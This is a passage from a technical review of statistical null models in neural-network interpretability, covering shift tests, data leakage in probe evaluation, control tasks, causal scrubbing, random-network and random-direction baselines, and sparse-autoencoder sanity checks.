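Recordings from unrelated experiments gave similar errors, 36% in a monkey's motor cortex and 23% in the auditory cortex of rats. One earlier study had tried to correct for drift by shuffling activity within blocks of trials, but this still produced false positives because activity drifts within blocks too.

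Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein instead compared each neuron with the expected rewards from other recording sessions, which drift in similar ways but cannot have influenced it. This treats whole sessions as exchangeable. About 10% of the random neurons passed this test, as chance predicts, and 29% of the genuine ones did, so the method lost some power. In published recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons that passed fell from 32% to 3.6%. A reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, accepts that slow fluctuations in both series make the claim hard to demonstrate, but maintains that the neurons encode these values.

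When there is only one long sequence and no other sessions to use, the researcher can slide the labels along the text as a unit. Unlike free shuffling, this preserves the dependence between neighbours. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) explains this for astronomical and other time series.

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, works out the test's error rate. The test keeps a central segment of one sequence fixed and shifts the other from N steps back to N steps forward, measuring the association at each of the 2N + 1 positions. Let m be the number of positions, including the real alignment, where the association is at least as strong as in the real alignment. Harris gives examples in which using m/(2N + 1) as the p-value rejects a true null hypothesis at twice the nominal rate. Shifts between −N and N do not form a group,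 since two in the same direction can add up to more than N.

Harris proves that the probability that m ≤ M is at most M/(N + 1). With N = 19, the test can reject at the 5% level only if the real alignment beats every shift. Harris simulated 1,000 pairs of unrelated 300-step sequences, and the test rejected 10 of them. It detected 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

The bound requires one of the sequences to be stationary, meaning that its distribution doesn't depend on position in the text. Titles, opening sentences and the first token of a prompt often violate this, so a researcher may have to leave them out.

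Another option is to shift the labels along the text and move any that pass the end to the beginning. These circular shifts form a group, but *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), on brain responses to natural sounds such as speech, found that short shifts leave the two signals partly aligned. The shifted copies then keep some of any real association, which reduces statistical power, and short recordings have too few long shifts to use instead. A 50-token document also has too few long shifts.

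Data alone cannot confirm that the chosen blocks or shifts are right. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on one another, tests exchangeability by looking for patterns over time. It proves that such a test can refute exchangeability but that no procedure can certify it from a single sequence. The researcher therefore has to justify the choice using knowledge of how the texts were produced.

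### When training and test data share a document

Dependence between vectors can distort a probe's score even before researchers shuffle any labels. If they split the vectors at random into training and test sets, tokens from the same document end up in both sets, and the probe can score well by recognising the document.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers reanalysed data behind claims that language models process text as the brain does. Those claims rest on how well a model's hidden states predict brain activity. In the main dataset, volunteers read short passages in a scanner that recorded one image per sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content, which encoded only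 which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were.

With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL, the language model that had scored highest. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. The choice of split reversed the ranking of the model's layers, with early and late layers doing best when the split divided passages and middle layers doing best when it kept them whole. In another dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted brain activity no better than chance when the split kept each story whole.

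Similar leaks occur in probes of language models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), on detecting false answers to questions about scientists, compared random splits with splits that kept all questions about one person together. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so .5 is chance. On three models, a small neural network used as a probe scored .68 to .77 when the people in the test data were absent from the training data, and .86 to .90 when the same people appeared in both. Another detection method gained less than .03 from the leak, so the random split also distorted the comparison between methods.

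*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found the problem through a negative control. Its probe, meant to distinguish honest from dishonest models, also scored close to 1.0 at distinguishing two models fine-tuned on random halves of unrelated data. Short, formulaic answers had produced nearly identical activations, and these near-duplicates appeared on both sides of the split. The paper then kept each cluster of near-duplicates on one side.

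Leakage between training and test data can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. After a random split, the closest training example to a test example was often the other half of its pair, which had the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was .244, well below chance, and rose to .56 when the split kept each pair together.

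Not every probe depends on such overlap. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in a model's reasoning, put all variants of a problem on the same side of the split and found that AUROC changed by at most .003 on each of five models. But the size of a leak is hard to predict. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model, and of its own earlier versions. Some studies now prevent leaks by design. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), for example, never lets a template context appear in both training and test data, and keeps each pair of contrasting sentences together.

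Splitting and shuffling are separate decisions, and mistakes in them have different consequences. When labels are constant within a document, the two decisions give four combinations.

| | Shuffle labels token by token | Shuffle labels between whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Split tokens at random | Only the real probe gains by recognising documents, so false positives are very common | Real and shuffled probes both gain, so the test is valid but has little power |
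| Split by whole document | No probe gains this way, but the null distribution is too narrow | The test is valid and has more power |

### Control tasks

Words can also act as blocks. A probe for parts of speech might learn that "walk" is usually a verb and recognise the word without using anything the network has computed about the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a comparison in which each distinct word is assigned a random part of speech and every occurrence of the word gets that tag. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word.

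Hewitt and Liang's control task works like a permutation that treats all occurrences of a word as one block, although it draws new tags from the overall tag frequencies instead of rearranging the existing ones. Shuffling tags token by token would have made memorisation impossible, so almost any probe would have looked good by comparison.

They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. On ELMo, a language model of the time, the results were:

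| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links between words, neural network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the neural network was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising random tags. For grammatical links, it did slightly better on the random task than on the real one. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

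Selectivity compares the real task with a single random labelling, so it isn't a p-value. Repeating the random assignment many times would yield something like a p-value, but real tags would still not be exchangeable with random ones. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas its random tag never changes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing each word's tag removes the ambiguity of natural language and leaves a task a lookup table can solve.

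In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a randomly initialised network. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the network, although Hewitt and Liang treat it as a measure of the probe's capacity to memorise. Low selectivity may mean that the network makes words easy to identify, not that the probe is too flexible. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). These tasks are informative about memorisation, but they do not give a test with a known error rate.

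### Shuffling inputs and activations

The shuffles described so far don't change the network's computation, except where a researcher uses the shuffled labels to build a steering vector. Researchers also shuffle the words in a network's input, the hidden states it computes, or the individual coordinates of those states, and each of these shuffles tests a different hypothesis.

| What the researcher shuffles | What it preserves | What it destroys | What the network receives |
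|---|---|---|---|
| The order of words in the input | Which words occur, and how often | Grammar, phrases and the order of ideas | Unnatural text, from which it computes its own hidden states |
| Hidden states between prompts | Each vector, including the correlations between its coordinates | The match between that vector and the rest of the run | Real vectors in combinations that may never occur |
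| Each coordinate separately, across examples | The distribution of every coordinate | The correlations between coordinates | Usually nothing, but vectors it would almost never produce if the researcher patches them in |

Shuffled word order works better as a baseline than as a test. The hypothesis that order makes no difference to a language model is false for almost any text, so rejecting it is uninteresting, but the size of the difference can be informative. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures how well two language models predict a passage of 30 tokens after reading the preceding text, either intact or with its tokens in random order. The gap between the two conditions measures how much the order of the earlier tokens improves prediction, beyond which tokens they are. The main analysis uses one fixed shuffle for each passage and context length, and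 a repeat with 20 shuffles checks how much the choice of shuffle matters.

### Swapped hidden states and causal scrubbing

Patching one prompt's hidden state into another prompt's run keeps every coordinate of the vector together, but the researcher still has to specify which swaps should make no difference. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) turns an explanation of a network into a precise claim about which swaps those are.

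Their introductory example is a network that reads three numbers. According to the explanation, component A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D records whether at least one of those two numbers is greater than 3, and C does not matter. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are greater than 3, so the explanation implies that A's activation can move between the two runs without harm. B's activation cannot, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

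The explanation groups inputs with the same value of a feature into blocks, and implies that activations are exchangeable within each block. Causal scrubbing swaps activations within blocks as much as the explanation allows, all at once, working back from the output to the input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research prefers to swap an activation with one from another input rather than set it to zero or its average. The claim under test is usually that the activation contains no information relevant to the task, not that the network could do without the component. Zeroing can put the network in states it never normally reaches, and this alone may lower performance. Swapping preserves the activation's usual size and variation and removes only its connection to the current input.

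The researchers tested a simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35% of the model's performance. After revisions such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86%. For a network that checks whether brackets balance, their most detailed explanation recovered 72%, while two less detailed versions recovered 88% and 84%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, so they can fail in more ways.

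These percentages measure how much of the behaviour remains and are not p-values. A co-author later admitted being confused about how to interpret them. A high score can also be misleading, because the method cannot show which of two features a component responds to if they always occur together in the data.

Swapping can improve performance by breaking correlations between activations. If two activations are positively correlated, their sum varies more than it would if they were independent. Drawing them from different inputs removes the extra variation. If that variation was harmful noise, the scrubbed network does better and the explanation looks more accurate than it is. Swapping combines real activations in a way the network would not. The problem can grow with the number of sources, and a single run under the most detailed bracket explanation mixes activations from up to 51 inputs.

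### Shuffling each coordinate separately

Coordinate shuffling starts from a table with one row per text and one column per coordinate of the hidden state. The researcher shuffles each column independently, which preserves every coordinate's mean and variance but removes nearly all correlation between coordinates.

Reblitz-Richardson shuffles the values within each column independently to get a reference for how many independent directions a set of hidden states occupies. The measure is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. Two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 2. If their correlation is .9, the variances along the principal axes are 1.9 and 0.1, and the ratio falls to 4/3.62, or about 1.1. Shuffling would bring it back to about 2.

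Reblitz-Richardson measures the decision to refuse a request in the hidden states of the last tokens before a model's answer. Across four models, the participation ratio of these states was between about 9 and 15, only 4–8% of the shuffled reference. In a space this narrow, even random directions overlap heavily with any small set of directions, so a test of whether a concept lies within such a set has little power.

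The shuffled reference is a weak standard by itself, because nobody expects the coordinates of a hidden state to be uncorrelated. The reported figures imply that its participation ratio is above 200 for the three models measured on 240 texts, close to the maximum of 239 for that many texts. Hidden states from the body of the text also reach only roughly 13–47% of the reference. Comparing positions in the same texts is more informative, and Reblitz-Richardson reports participation ratios 2.6 to 9.4 times higher in the body of the text than at the decision.

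The reference also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a researcher first rotated the hidden states onto their principal axes, the columns would already be uncorrelated. Shuffling them would then barely change the participation ratio, so the ratio for the same data would be about 100% of the reference.

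## Untrained networks as the comparison

Shuffling labels or hidden states doesn't change a network's trained weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead replaces them with untrained weights to test how much of a result depends on what the network learned. Any part of the result that remains must come from the input text, the architecture and the interpretability method.

### Randomise, rerun, rank

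The researcher gives the same architecture B different sets of random weights, reruns the whole method on each random network with the same texts, and ranks the trained network's score among the B random networks' scores. For a probe, this means fitting a new probe to each network and comparing accuracy on held-out data. The null hypothesis has to be about the scores, because we already know that the trained weights are not another random draw.

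The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used 20 random networks. The trained network had to outscore all 20 to reach p < .05, because if even one scored higher, p would be 2/21, or about .095. A trained network that outscores 99% of all random networks would still have an 18% chance of missing significance. A November 2026 revision uses 100 random networks, so four can score higher and p is still 5/101, just under .05. The same trained network would then miss significance less than 1% of the time.

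The paper applies the test to three probing results, each with tenfold cross-validation. Two use BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and the third uses Pythia-160m, a language model with about 160 million parameters.

| Property | Network and probe | Weights redrawn | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT; linear probe on the average hidden state of each of 1,000 sentences | All | None |
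| Parts of speech | BERT; logistic regression on single tokens from 500 sentences | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m; ridge regression on the average hidden state of each place name | All except the embeddings | Final layers |

Every layer of BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. A confidence interval for that advantage would be more informative than the non-significant p-values.

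For parts of speech, the advantage over random networks was much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common tag. The revision warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Each token's identity already provides much of it, and random layers preserve that part. For contrast, the paper suggests a task whose answer cannot be read linearly from the tokens.

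The place-name experiment measures R², the share of variance in the coordinates that the probe explains. R² was about .45 for the embeddings alone and about .38 after the last random layer. (The first version's text gave .12 for the embeddings, which contradicted its statement that random layers lowered the figure to .38.) The trained network's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, yet the paper describes the improvement as slight. A slight improvement can be that many standard deviations because the random networks' scores vary so little.

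Beating the random networks' R² of .38 is also a weak test. A trained network with a final-layer R² of .42 would pass it, even though the coordinates would be harder to read there than in the embeddings, where R² is .45. The paper's conclusion that Pythia encodes space beyond the geometry of its embeddings requires the trained layers to beat .45 as well.

Testing every layer also requires a correction for multiple tests. With BERT's 12 layers and 100 random networks, Holm's method cannot give an adjusted p-value below 12/101, or about .12, and reaching .05 would take at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks, because a single test then accounts for the search over layers.

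### Differences other than the concept

A significant result shows that the trained network's score is unusual among random networks. But training changes many properties of hidden states at once, and several of them can affect a probe's score.

Training can change the scale of a network's hidden states, which can affect probe scores. A ridge probe chooses weights w to minimise its squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖². If training makes every hidden state c times longer, the probe can make the same predictions with weights 1/c as large, which makes the penalty 1/c² as large. Making hidden states ten times longer therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. If the researcher uses the same λ for the trained and untrained networks, their scores can differ even when they contain identical information. Choosing λ separately for each network, using only its training folds, removes this difference.

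Covariance matters for a similar reason. Along each principal axis of the data, ridge regression multiplies the fitted weight by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the total squared spread of the training data along that axis. With λ = 10, an axis with s² = 90 keeps 90% of its weight and one with s² = 10 keeps half. If training stretches the hidden states along an axis that reflects, say, formality or word frequency but happens to correlate with sentiment, the probe's score can rise even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment itself.

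Random layers also tend to preserve information about the current token's identity in their hidden states, while a trained layer may overwrite it with information useful for predicting other tokens. A trained network can therefore score below random ones on a task that depends mainly on which words occur, even though it has learned more about language.

The first version of the paper claimed that complete reinitialisation leaves no dead-salmon artefacts. Apart from the test's ordinary false positives, this is true of artefacts that random networks reproduce, but not of those that training creates, such as a change in scale. To rule those out, the comparison network would have to be trained too, but without the relationship under study. Partially trained checkpoints, which the paper lists among its alternatives, come closer to this, although a checkpoint may already have learned part of the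 concept.

### Keeping the trained embeddings

A network whose weights have all been redrawn at random still assigns each token the same vector every time it appears. If we ignore the later layers, the average hidden state of a review with n tokens is (1/n)Σe(t), where e(t) is the vector for token t. A linear probe with weights w computes (1/n)Σwᵀe(t) from this average, so it gives each token a score and averages the scores. It can learn a low score for "awful" whether e("awful") is trained or random.

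Random embeddings prevent the probe from generalising between words. If "dreadful" never occurs in the training reviews, its score will be roughly arbitrary. Trained embeddings tend to place it near "awful", so the probe can score it sensibly. A trained network could therefore outperform fully random ones because of its embeddings, even if its attention heads and later layers contribute nothing.

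Keeping the embeddings and redrawing everything else removes that explanation. This suits the place-name experiment, because a probe on fully random embeddings could learn only from the pieces that names share, such as "-ville" or "-burg", and almost any trained network would beat it. But keeping the embeddings also makes the random networks a less natural population, because their layers did not develop together with those embeddings as the trained layers did. In Pythia, the random layers made the coordinates harder to read.

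A researcher can compare a result with both fully random networks and otherwise random networks with trained embeddings. A result that beats only the first points to knowledge about individual words. The second comparison and the score of the embeddings alone are the relevant baselines for a claim that a network computes something from context.

### Rotated hidden states

Random rotations are among the less compute-intensive null models that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. The researcher multiplies every hidden state at the chosen layer by the same random orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. This requires no retraining and at most one more run of the network. However, for a linear probe with an L2 penalty, the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

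Suppose the original probe gives hidden state h the score wᵀh + b. If we replace h with Qh and w with Qw, the score stays the same, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix and so (Qw)ᵀ(Qh) + b = wᵀQᵀQh + b = wᵀh + b. The penalty is also unchanged, since ‖Qw‖ = ‖w‖. Every probe on the original data thus has a counterpart on the rotated data with the same predictions and penalty. The best probe's counterpart is the best probe for the rotated data, so accuracy is identical on every held-out fold.

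In two dimensions, h = (3, 1) and w = (2, −1) give a score of 6 − 1 = 5. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn gives (−1, 3) and (1, 2), and the score is still −1 + 6 = 5.

With B rotations, all B scores tie with the real one, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. The test is valid but has no power. The finding that a probe "did no better than on rotated hidden states" would follow from algebra, whatever the network had learned.

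The result depends on the L2 penalty. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, changes under rotation, and so does the effect of rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before fitting. In either case, rotation can change the scores, but the difference reflects whether the information lines up with individual coordinates. Rotation is more useful for interventions. If the researcher rotates the hidden states during a run, the later layers receive vectors that no longer match their weights. This can test whether a patching or steering effect depends on that match, although it presumably does in almost any trained network.

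### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) also used random networks to test methods that map which pixels matter to an image classifier. They randomised a trained network's weights progressively from the output layer down to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. These networks had memorised their training data but could only guess on new images, so they come close to a trained comparison that lacks the relationship under study.

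The simplest method, which scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the output, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, also passed both. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such a method cannot help debug a model.

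Integrated Gradients averages gradients over faded versions of the image. Its result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. A bird was still recognisable in its maps after they randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the pixel scores, but fell to about zero when they kept them.

These tests measure the similarity between two maps and treat a large change as a pass, rather than ranking the trained network or its map against a null distribution. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed why this can reward bad explanations. A common similarity measure, SSIM, contains the factor (2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated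 noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the method that produced them passes easily.

A good explanation may also rightly change little when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can make the grass affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for random weights implying that a group of activations at least ten times weaker than another group of equal size makes the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that bypass some layers, class scores remained correlated with the original ones after the researchers randomised a layer.

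Binder and colleagues also ran a test that blurs the parts of the image that each method's map ranks highest, without changing the network. Guided Backpropagation was better at identifying regions that affected the prediction than several gradient methods that had outperformed it under weight randomisation. The test is imperfect because blurred images are unusual inputs. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only to check whether an explanation changes at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

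An exchangeable version of the test would compute maps for many random networks and check whether the trained network's map differs from theirs more than they differ from one another. Pure noise would no longer pass, because all the maps would be equally dissimilar. This version would have less power, since a method whose maps are noisy but do contain information about the network might also fail.

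### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model read passages where a latent is active, write an explanation, and use it to predict where else the latent is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the auto-interpretability score.

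In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model's weights before training, weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and the same redrawn weights with the trained embeddings restored. In many settings, trained and random models had similar auto-interpretability scores, especially at the largest sizes. At the smallest sizes, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

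The versions with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the version with its true initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because weight sizes change during training. A researcher who used only the initial weights might therefore have attributed a difference to learned features when it came partly from weight size.

A further control kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. Its scores inevitably fell to about chance, because the input no longer contained any information about the text. The result still confirms that the scoring pipeline does not produce high scores without that information. Random networks score well because their hidden states still depend consistently on the tokens.

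The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over distinct tokens. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed low in the random ones. A latent for a single token is easy to explain, so it can score highly without reflecting any learned computation, and averaging scores over latents hides this.

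An answer in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline. Heap and colleagues likewise limit their claim to the aggregate scores and say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. They cite earlier work in which SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Their result is therefore mainly evidence about how well a score detects learning.

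Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. Some of their baselines fixed the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values, and another let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the baselines came close to ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
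|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | .79 | .85 |
| Auto-interpretability | .87 | .90 |
| Probing with a few latents | .69 | .72 |
| Editing facts through latents | .73 | .72 |

These baselines are less random than the networks in the earlier comparisons, because their unfrozen parts still learn from real hidden states. The directions that could move had to keep a cosine of at least .8 with their starting points, which still allows a learned component of length .6, since .8² + .6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random directions typically have cosines of about .02 with any given concept, so a component of .6 allows a great deal of learning. The fully frozen directions are a stricter test of whether the dictionary itself has to be learned.

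Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the frequent ones. This is more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the correct features, though its relevance to real networks depends on how closely the artificial data resemble their activations.

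The scores' low statistical power may explain part of the narrow gap on real data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. Two of its measures failed several checks, and the others were noisier and less able to distinguish SAEs at different stages of training than expected. If a score barely changes as an SAE learns, a random baseline scoring nearly as well as the SAE is weak evidence of what the SAE has learned.

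### Several explanations with the same p-value

A better score would not solve the problem of identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as deeper than random artefacts. Its revised version illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

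A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set every unit outside it to zero and check whether the output stays the same. With B at zero, the output equals A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} passes with a perfect score. {B} passes for the same reason, {A, B} also passes, and only the empty circuit fails. Comparing the network with random ones would not help choose among the three passing circuits, because they have the same score and would receive the same p-value.

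Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No preference for simplicity can break this tie, because swapping the names of A and B leaves the network unchanged.

More interventions can settle the question. If the researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} omits A, so it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when X is 0. Setting B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts every result. When at least one candidate fits all the evidence exactly, adding interventions can shrink the set of candidates that do, but never enlarge it.

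In this example, the researcher knows which units to change. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts. Finding interventions that separate them is an open problem, according to the paper.

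## Random directions

Comparing a result with untrained networks requires redrawing all or most of the weights. In many studies, researchers instead keep the trained network and randomise a single direction. The meaning of this comparison depends on how they draw that direction.

### Drawing uniformly from the sphere

An isotropic direction, like the control Itai and colleagues used, is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The null hypothesis is that the tested direction is no different from one drawn this way. According to *SteerCheck*, the isotropic null "preserves nothing but scale".

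A direction computed from activations violates this hypothesis even when it represents no concept. Suppose a researcher splits activations at random into groups of n₁ and n₂ and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The split is arbitrary, so the difference cannot represent a concept. If the activations are independent and have covariance matrix Σ, the difference has covariance (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)Σ. Larger groups make the difference shorter, but it still tends to point along the directions in which activations vary most.

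For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9 and 1. An isotropic direction has a 50% chance of lying closer to the first axis than to the second. If the activations are normally distributed, the difference between two random groups has about an 80% chance of doing so.

Covariance-matched directions remove this discrepancy. The researcher estimates Σ from real activations, draws a vector from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and rescales it to unit length. The difference between the mean activations of two large random groups, rescaled the same way, has approximately the same distribution. If the labels are meaningless and the activations are independent, the real direction is therefore approximately exchangeable with covariance-matched ones.

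This argument applies to differences in means, the usual way to compute a steering vector, but not to every probe. When the labels are meaningless, the weights of an unpenalised least-squares probe have a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so they vary most in the directions where the activations vary least. Covariance-matched draws can therefore be a worse comparison for such a probe than isotropic ones.

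Separately from uneven variance, activations can also share a large common offset. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that two random text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images, have an average cosine of .75. The average between a text activation and an image activation is .65. Subtracting one activation from another cancels any offset they share, but the difference still has uneven covariance.

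### The size of the discrepancy

In d dimensions, the squared cosines between an isotropic random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. By symmetry, they all have the same average, 1/d. The cosine with any fixed direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 when d = 1,000.

The typical cosine between a covariance-matched direction and a principal axis of the activations depends on the axis's share of the total variance. If that share is w, the average squared component along the axis before rescaling is a fraction w of the average squared length, which suggests a typical cosine of about √w. For an axis with 30% of the variance, that is about .55.

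This rule overstates the cosine somewhat, because draws with a large component along the axis are also longer, so rescaling shrinks them more. If the other 70% of the variance is spread evenly over the remaining 999 axes, the squared cosine is close to .3g²/(.3g² + .7), where g is a standard normal number. The root-mean-square cosine is then about .47 and the median absolute cosine about .40, both more than ten times the isotropic value.

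Suppose a researcher tests whether a direction is unusually well aligned with that principal axis. Only 5% of isotropic directions have a cosine above .062 in absolute value, so the researcher uses .062 as the threshold. But about 92% of covariance-matched directions exceed it, so a direction built from meaningless labels would usually pass. The test is valid for the hypothesis that the direction is uniform on the sphere, but as a test of whether the labels matter, it has a false-positive rate of about 92%.

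*SteerCheck* also includes a compromise between the two nulls. It finds the eight axes along which activations vary most and draws uniformly from the directions in their span. The eight axes are weighted equally, so no single axis dominates the draws, and a draw has a typical cosine of 1/√8, or about .35, with each axis. However, this null excludes all directions outside the span, and the choice of eight axes is a judgement call.

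A random direction can still be an informative control when it has a larger effect than the chosen direction. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) studied SAE directions chosen to suppress personal information, such as names, in a language model's output. At layer 20 of a Gemma model, a random direction matched for strength changed the target's log-probability more than the chosen direction did in all 50 validation pairs. The chosen direction was also no more selective than other directions from the same SAE.

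### The dispute over reconstruction errors

The best-known finding that shrank when researchers changed the random direction concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE reconstructs a hidden state imperfectly, and its error is the vector from the original to the reconstruction. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced hidden states in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. As a control, Gurnee replaced each hidden state with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer.

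Gurnee called the errors pathological. The gap did not come from a few extreme tokens, and it persisted when Gurnee replaced only one hidden state per text. In an April 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team noted that random controls matched on angle gave the same result. The team took the gap as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and suggested that understanding these errors could help diagnose the method's shortcomings.

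Gurnee acknowledged that using an isotropic control might be a problem. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with two more realistic kinds of noise. One was the difference between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the other was the difference between two real activations from unrelated tokens. Like Gurnee, they scaled the noise to the length of the SAE's error.

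Using differences between activations as noise relies on the common assumption that networks store information in each activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions, x ≈ b + Σfᵢdᵢ. Subtracting one activation from another cancels b and leaves a weighted sum of feature directions. The noise therefore moves the hidden state along directions that the network plausibly uses, without favouring any particular concept.

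Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE reconstructions change a model's predictions far more than isotropic noise does, but most of the difference disappeared when they used more realistic, covariance-matched noise. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with widely differing numbers of active latents changed the predictions about as much as this noise did. The match varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. They relied on the average KL divergence and noted that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

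The original gap was therefore large mostly because isotropic noise has an unusually small effect on GPT-2. Most of the noise vector's length lies along directions in which activations hardly vary, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to changes in those directions.

Earlier work found that pushing a hidden state along an SAE direction changes the output more than pushing it along a random one, which suggested that SAEs find directions the network uses. Lee and Heimersheim's results weakened this claim. All the SAE directions they tested had more effect than isotropic random directions, but compared with covariance-matched differences, some had more effect and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it activates at once. SAEs that activate fewer latents had more influential directions.

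Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than only its hidden states. The directions from these SAEs had no stronger effect on the output than those from ordinary SAEs, although their training might be expected to make them matter more. They suggest that the end-to-end directions may be closer to isotropic. If so, the ranking of the two methods partly reflects covariance.

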